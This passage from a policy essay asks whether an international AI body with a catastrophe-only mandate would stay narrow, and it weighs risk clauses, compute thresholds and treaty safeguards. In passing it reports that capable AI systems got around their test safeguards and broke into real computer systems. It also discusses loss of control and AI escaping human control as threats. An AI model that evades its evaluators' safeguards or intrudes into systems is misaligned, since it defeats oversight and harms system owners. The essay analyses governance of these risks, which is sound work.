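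A body can also pass both checks and still have too much power. Kreuder-Sonnen accepts that an emergency may justify exceptional measures if nothing milder would work, and he judges the World Health Organization's conduct during SARS more favorably than the austerity that creditors imposed on Greece. But he argues that an emergency can't justify making such powers permanent, and that doing so requires some form of democratic approval. Governments approved the World Health Organization's powers in 2005, when they negotiated the new health rules and each kept the right to reject them. The Security Council never asked states outside the Council to approve its power to legislate.

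## Whether a catastrophe-only AI mandate would stay narrow

By late 2026 several groups of governments had called for international control of advanced AI, but none had published a draft charter for a body to carry it out. Their statements leave the limits of its mandate open. Some academics have tried to design a mandate with fixed limits, but even their designs contain words or powers that a later majority could use to expand it.

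### Calls and designs

Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. They do not propose any thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

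The signatories had a specific danger in mind, because capable AI systems had recently got around the safeguards on their tests and broken into real computer systems. But they described the danger as "serious risks to safety and security" and added that the response should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A charter with this wording would have a narrow trigger for meetings but a broad purpose. Even to call a meeting, somebody at the institution would have to determine that a model had crossed a threshold, and the Security Council's determinations of a threat to the peace have come to have major consequences.

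Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting in October. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, called for clear rules against the misuse of AI, particularly for cyberattacks and disinformation, according to the newspaper Cotidianul. His ministry also raised military uses and the effects on democracy and the economy. Experts from the interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms. Neculăescu spoke only weeks after the appeal, and its wording did not exclude the topics he raised, although one minister's remarks don't set a mandate.

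The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which governments and companies signed on 9 November, kept closer to severe risks. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down their systems, even during training and internal use. The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories, including Britain and Japan, whereas the first press reports listed six.

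The Paris signatories were more cautious about a permanent body, agreeing only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and "what its scope could be". But governments are also to protect whistleblowers who report "systemic risks" and to clarify who is liable for "large-scale damages". The signatories didn't define these wider terms, and a labor minister could apply both to a wave of layoffs.

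Bayer's proposed organization has the narrowest purpose of the academic designs, but the tool she gives it could be used for much more. Companies mostly sell their strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Her organization would license these connections and could strike violators off the register. Bayer bases the idea on companies' existing terms, which forbid military, surveillance and disinformation uses, and she wants her organization to "extend this logic". Content rules are outside its mandate, but the register would work just as well for enforcing them. The Financial Action Task Force's public lists were a similar tool, and they worked for each new subject without modification.

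*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and adds one of its own. Its proposal would require developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation to pass audits, and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause their work. The paper leaves out labor markets, the environment and global inequality because the proposals it reviews do not directly apply to them. But the risks it does cover include fake content, unreliability and bias, which few people would call catastrophes.

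Another approach is to give the body two purposes openly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an International AI Agency that would promote research and share benefits as well as monitor compliance. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Countries with no frontier developers would have a reason to join, and every government would know the broader purpose before ratifying it, but the mandate would no longer be limited to catastrophes.

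Many of these designs borrow from nuclear treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and reports the usual objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz answers that the analogy can still be useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The difference is serious for mandates because inspectors who track uranium rarely need to enter newsrooms or hospitals, but the same AI model may be used in both.

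### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, the Security Council discussed the same danger. Its members had previously discussed AI more broadly. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organized an informal meeting on AI's impact on hate speech and disinformation (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). In September 2025, members also raised digital inequality (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). The 2026 meeting was the first they devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

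As Council president, France had to explain why the subject belonged there. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This is a modest step for the Council, which has required states to keep biological and chemical weapons from private groups since Resolution 1540. Loss of control fits this reasoning less well because it can happen without a hostile group. The closest precedent is the Ebola resolution, in which the Council called an outbreak a threat to the peace although nobody had caused it deliberately.

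The United States objected to where the discussion might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". The first remark describes mandate creep, but his objection did not depend on it. He rejected any scheme of global control, so even a body that was certain to stay narrow would not have satisfied him. Washington showed that it was willing to cooperate on AI by agreeing that same week to exchange information with China about AI incidents.

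China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted governments to "attach equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An AI body that gave the two equal weight would take on much of the agenda of the Paris and New Delhi summits.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* also went beyond accidents and weapons. It named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. It also proposed licensing and compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers. Concentration of power may well be as dangerous as the other two, but few governments would agree to an organization tasked with preventing it, because that organization would have to examine market shares and how governments use AI on their own citizens.

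Others thought the meeting too narrow. The former OECD chief of staff who wrote in IPS Journal blamed the Council's mandate for leaving out algorithmic discrimination, unequal access to computing power, young people's mental health and online violence against women. By her account, many members had also warned that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The Council's existing mandate thus limited its discussion of a new subject, but the meeting was a briefing, and members did not have to decide where those limits lay.

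### Five requests under three clauses

Suppose a new organization has the power to set rules for AI systems and inspect their developers, and its founders are choosing among three ways to define its scope.

- The risk clause covers "serious risks to safety and security" from AI, in the words of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal.
- The death-toll clause covers events in which AI could kill more than 10,000 people.
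- The closed list covers models that can substantially help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, attack critical infrastructure without human direction, or copy themselves and escape human control. It covers nothing else.

Members then bring five requests.

| Request | Risk clause | Death-toll clause | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curb AI disinformation before an election | Covered | Only if someone predicts mass violence | Not covered |
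| Slow down mass job loss | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered |
| Prevent AI attacks on hospitals | Covered | Usually too few deaths | Covered |
| Inspect a military AI system | Covered | Covered, for most powerful weapons | Covered if it has a listed ability |
| Regulate a small model that matches last year's frontier | Covered if the risk is serious | Depends on a forecast | Covered if it has a listed ability |

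A Romanian delegate would have a good case for covering disinformation under the risk clause, because Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign. Under the death-toll clause, the delegate would have to forecast deaths. More than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, so on that precedent the request would meet a threshold of 1,000 deaths but probably not one of 10,000.

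The closed list excludes disinformation only if the drafters word it carefully. Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of dangerous capabilities from the research literature that includes "persuasion & manipulation" and "political strategy" alongside weapons acquisition. A treaty that copied that list would cover election campaigns from the start.

The death-toll clause could be read to cover job loss. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had death rates 50 to 100 percent higher the following year. Suppose that AI put ten million people out of work, that 4 in 1,000 of them would normally die in a year, and that the rate rose by half. There would be 20,000 extra deaths. This calculation is crude because it applies a finding about one group of men to everyone, but a clause worded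 with "could" does not require a more precise estimate. The drafters could exclude job loss by requiring that the deaths result from a single event and have a direct physical cause.

The death-toll clause works least well for cyberattacks on hospitals. In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced English hospitals to cancel roughly 19,000 appointments, and health officials reported no deaths from it. Most governments would want an AI body to prevent a worse version, but few such attacks would kill 10,000 people. To meet the threshold, the organization's staff would be tempted to argue that the same model could attack every hospital at once. The closed list avoids this problem because it defines the mandate by what a model can do rather than by how many people it would kill. Police would still handle ordinary criminals who use ordinary software.

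All three definitions cover military systems unless the treaty exempts them, and governments would insist on an exemption. The UN General Assembly excluded the military field from its scientific panel's remit. An exemption would let a government shield a dangerous training run by calling it military. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has a similar gap, because a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine.

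Even the closed list gives discretion to whoever runs the tests. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarize, points out that a model that passes a test of biological knowledge can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon. The campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. This rule is more cautious, but it would extend the organization's reach without changing the list, because no developer can prove that a model lacks an ability that nobody measures well.

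### What a compute threshold does over time

Inspectors cannot tell from a list of abilities which models to test, and developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. Most proposals therefore start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It correlates with ability, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips and electricity involved. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. Treaty proposals set lower thresholds: 10²⁴ in the proposal by Trager and colleagues, 10²³ in one by Tolga Bilge and 10²¹ in one by Miotti and Wasil. The 10²¹ threshold would have covered OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 system that could write passable paragraphs, which Belfield puts at 2×10²¹.

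Models trained below a fixed computation threshold become more capable over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶/*r*ᵗ operations after *t* years.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
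| 3 times | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²³ |

After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with 1/27 of the computation at the slower rate, or 1/216 at the faster one. Even the larger amount is less than a fifth of what Belfield estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. Computation also gets cheaper, so the cost of matching the model falls even faster.

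Both rates are uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After three years, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could therefore take anywhere from 6.8×10²³ to 1.7×10²⁵ operations, a 25-fold range. The estimate also measures how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for dangerous abilities, and it omits improvements made after training. Later research suggests that some of the gains appear only in large models, which would slow small developers down. However, small developers can save much of the work by training their models on a larger model's answers.

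Nearly everyone agrees that a treaty would have to revise its threshold. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to do it, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute regulation, suggest every couple of months. Proposals differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise so that it always covers only the few largest systems, and his scheme concentrates on five to ten companies. Treaty proposals that address efficiency gains would lower it so that it keeps covering models of the same ability. Raising the threshold would keep the organization small but let last year's dangerous abilities spread. Lowering it would keep protection constant, but after a few years the organization would be regulating universities and start-ups.

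Regulating more developers is not mandate creep in the strict sense, because the purpose stays the same. But a start-up that suddenly had to admit international inspectors would see little difference, and its government might feel that it had agreed to control only a handful of giant companies in other countries.

The threshold may not have to fall as fast as the arithmetic implies, because defenders improve too. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used AI to repel the AI agents that attacked it in July. If other companies do the same, a model that could break into many networks in 2026 may find far fewer openings in 2029. Improving defenses this way works much better for software than for biology, because engineers can patch a server in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

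### Habermas's line and its critics

A catastrophe-only mandate depends on being able to separate preventing catastrophe from deciding who gains and who loses. Habermas relied on a similar separation when he proposed a world organization responsible only for peace and human rights, with economic questions left to negotiation among the great powers. Some philosophers who broadly shared his aims denied that the two could be kept separate.

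Cristina Lafont argued in *Alternative Visions of a New Global Order* (2008) that the rules of the world economy help cause extreme poverty, which violates basic human rights on a vast scale. She concluded that a world organization that protects human rights can't leave those rules to bargaining among the states that profit from them. Otherwise it would protect people from massacre but not from avoidable hunger, and she saw no principled reason for the difference. In a separate criticism that year, the political theorist William Scheuerman doubted that a world organization without the powers of a state could enforce even a narrow mandate impartially against strong countries.

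Habermas partly conceded the point in a 2008 essay on the legitimacy of a constitution for world society. He still limited the organization's enforcement powers to peace and human rights, but he proposed that a reformed General Assembly, representing citizens as well as states, also debate principles of justice for the economic negotiations. He thus keeps the limit on force, which is probably the more important one, but not the limit on which subjects the organization takes up, since an assembly that sets principles of economic justice has entered distributive politics.

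An AI treaty would have the same problem, because any limit on training decides who may build the most valuable systems. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, argue that a plan that locks in one country's technological lead will not look fair to its rivals. They cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries without frontier developers would similarly complain that the treaty required them to buy from established ones.

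However, an institution can affect who gains and who loses without having the power to distribute wealth. A court that settles a property dispute makes one party richer without running the economy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts weapons while governments settle the price of reactors elsewhere. Habermas's distinction also holds better for some catastrophes than for others. Nearly every government already condemns biological weapons, but experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and a government that doubts the danger will see a ban on a profitable training run as a loss imposed by others.

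### Refusing, widening or strengthening a body

Kratsios responded to the risk of drift by rejecting any global body, but the record supports this position less than it seems to. Hooghe and colleagues found that bodies with a closely specified task have seldom taken on new subjects. A body responsible for "safety and security" would be more like the general-purpose organizations, which grew much faster. So the evidence justifies rejecting a vague charter but not rejecting every charter. Staying out may not protect a country, either. Belfield's scheme would cut non-participants off from advanced chips, much as banks apply the Financial Action Task Force's rules to countries that have no vote in it. The United States could ignore such pressure, but most countries could not.

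Others see nothing wrong with a mandate that grows with its members' consent. Bayer would let groups such as the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopt stricter rules among themselves under the common organization. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is the best precedent, and the Agency lost little goodwill over it. But it matters who consents. When the Financial Action Task Force added subjects by consensus among its members, much of the burden fell on outsiders. Partial consent is also riskier for AI than it was for the IAEA. Brazil's refusal of the Protocol worries few people, but a single country with enough chips that refused an AI protocol could attract developers who wanted to avoid it.

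The objection that a narrow body neglects present harms is a serious one, since discrimination and job losses are happening now, while the catastrophes are forecasts. The former OECD official wrote that the social and economic consequences "can be just as serious as losing control over AI agents". But her argument supports creating more institutions, not necessarily giving one institution more subjects. The bodies she cites as models each began with a single problem: the International Energy Agency with oil supplies, the Financial Action Task Force with money laundering, and an OECD framework with corporate tax avoidance. The AI summits also show the danger of a wider agenda, which pushed out severe risk there within about two years. A narrow body might similarly draw ministers' attention away from jobs and bias, although no case so far shows that happening.

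At present, an AI body seems more likely to be too weak to act than to do too much. Stanciuc pointed out that the Paris signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit noted that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a center on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". Nuclear history also gives reason for pessimism. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. They doubt that a comparable agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

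An AI body that starts out weak could still see its mandate expand later. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe showing that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb made governments consider proposals they would normally have dismissed. A similar shock led to the Security Council's terrorism resolution of September 2001. A serious AI accident could likewise make governments consider expanding the powers of a modest existing organization, and they would not then spend months on the wording. Governments that fear an AI body becoming too powerful therefore have more reason to negotiate limits while it is weak than to wait.

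### Drafting a mandate that holds

Each of the options below draws on a restraint from an existing body, and each has a cost.

| Option | Where something similar has worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new ability on the list binds only states that ratify it | The IAEA's Additional Protocol | Gaps in coverage |
| The treaty names excluded subjects and denies implied powers | IAEA members' written limits on the state-level concept | Rigid if a new danger appears |
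| Members and regulated companies may challenge decisions in court | Kadi's case in the EU's courts | Judges tend to defer in a crisis |
| Emergency additions lapse unless national parliaments approve them | The Bundestag's votes on troops | A real danger might lapse too |
| Members may veto new subjects but not inspection findings | OPCW inspections, which continued through its members' quarrels | Findings become political targets |
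| Staff record their time by subject, with a reserved budget for the core task | No tested case; the IMF lacked both | Less flexibility |

A short clause combining several of these could read, "The organization may act only on the abilities listed in the annex. It has no other powers, whether by implication or through practice. An addition to the annex binds only states that have ratified it." The words about implication and practice address the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on implied powers. A court could still decide that an unlisted step, such as buying satellite images, was part of a listed task. But it would have much less room for interpretation than the judges had in 1949, and opponents of a wider reading could cite the clause.

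Requiring ratification for each addition also gives a frustrated majority an alternative to reinterpreting the treaty. The OPCW's majority chose reinterpretation in 2018 to gain the power to name attackers. Under an opt-in rule, the 82 states that wanted this power could have adopted it for themselves. Syria would not have joined, so the arrangement would have failed in the case that prompted it. An AI treaty would run the same risk, because a reckless developer's home state could also decline to opt in. Bayer's division of powers reduces the damage by letting states keep a veto over the basic standards but not over technical enforcement. A government could then refuse new subjects but could not suppress a finding on an old one.

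Ratification is too slow for updating the numerical threshold. Austria's Additional Protocol took almost six years to go from the Board's approval to entry into force. If efficiency tripled every year, the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 1.4×10²³ in six years, so each number would be out of date before it applied. A better method is to fix the list of abilities by treaty and let the threshold fall by a published formula, down to a floor. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ would reach a floor of 10²⁴ in a little over four years if efficiency tripled annually, and in about two and a half if it improved sixfold. To go lower, governments would have to ratify a new floor and say publicly that they wanted to regulate much smaller developers.

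Emergency additions could lapse after a year in any country whose parliament had not approved them, so that each government would have to defend them at home. Most parliaments probably could not act in less than a year, though AI changes a lot in that time.

The treaty also needs a rule on leaving, because a powerful member's threat to withdraw can stop the body's original work as easily as its overreach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on only three months' notice. An AI treaty could let a state reject any addition to the annex at once, but require a year's notice, with inspections continuing, before the state could stop following the original list.
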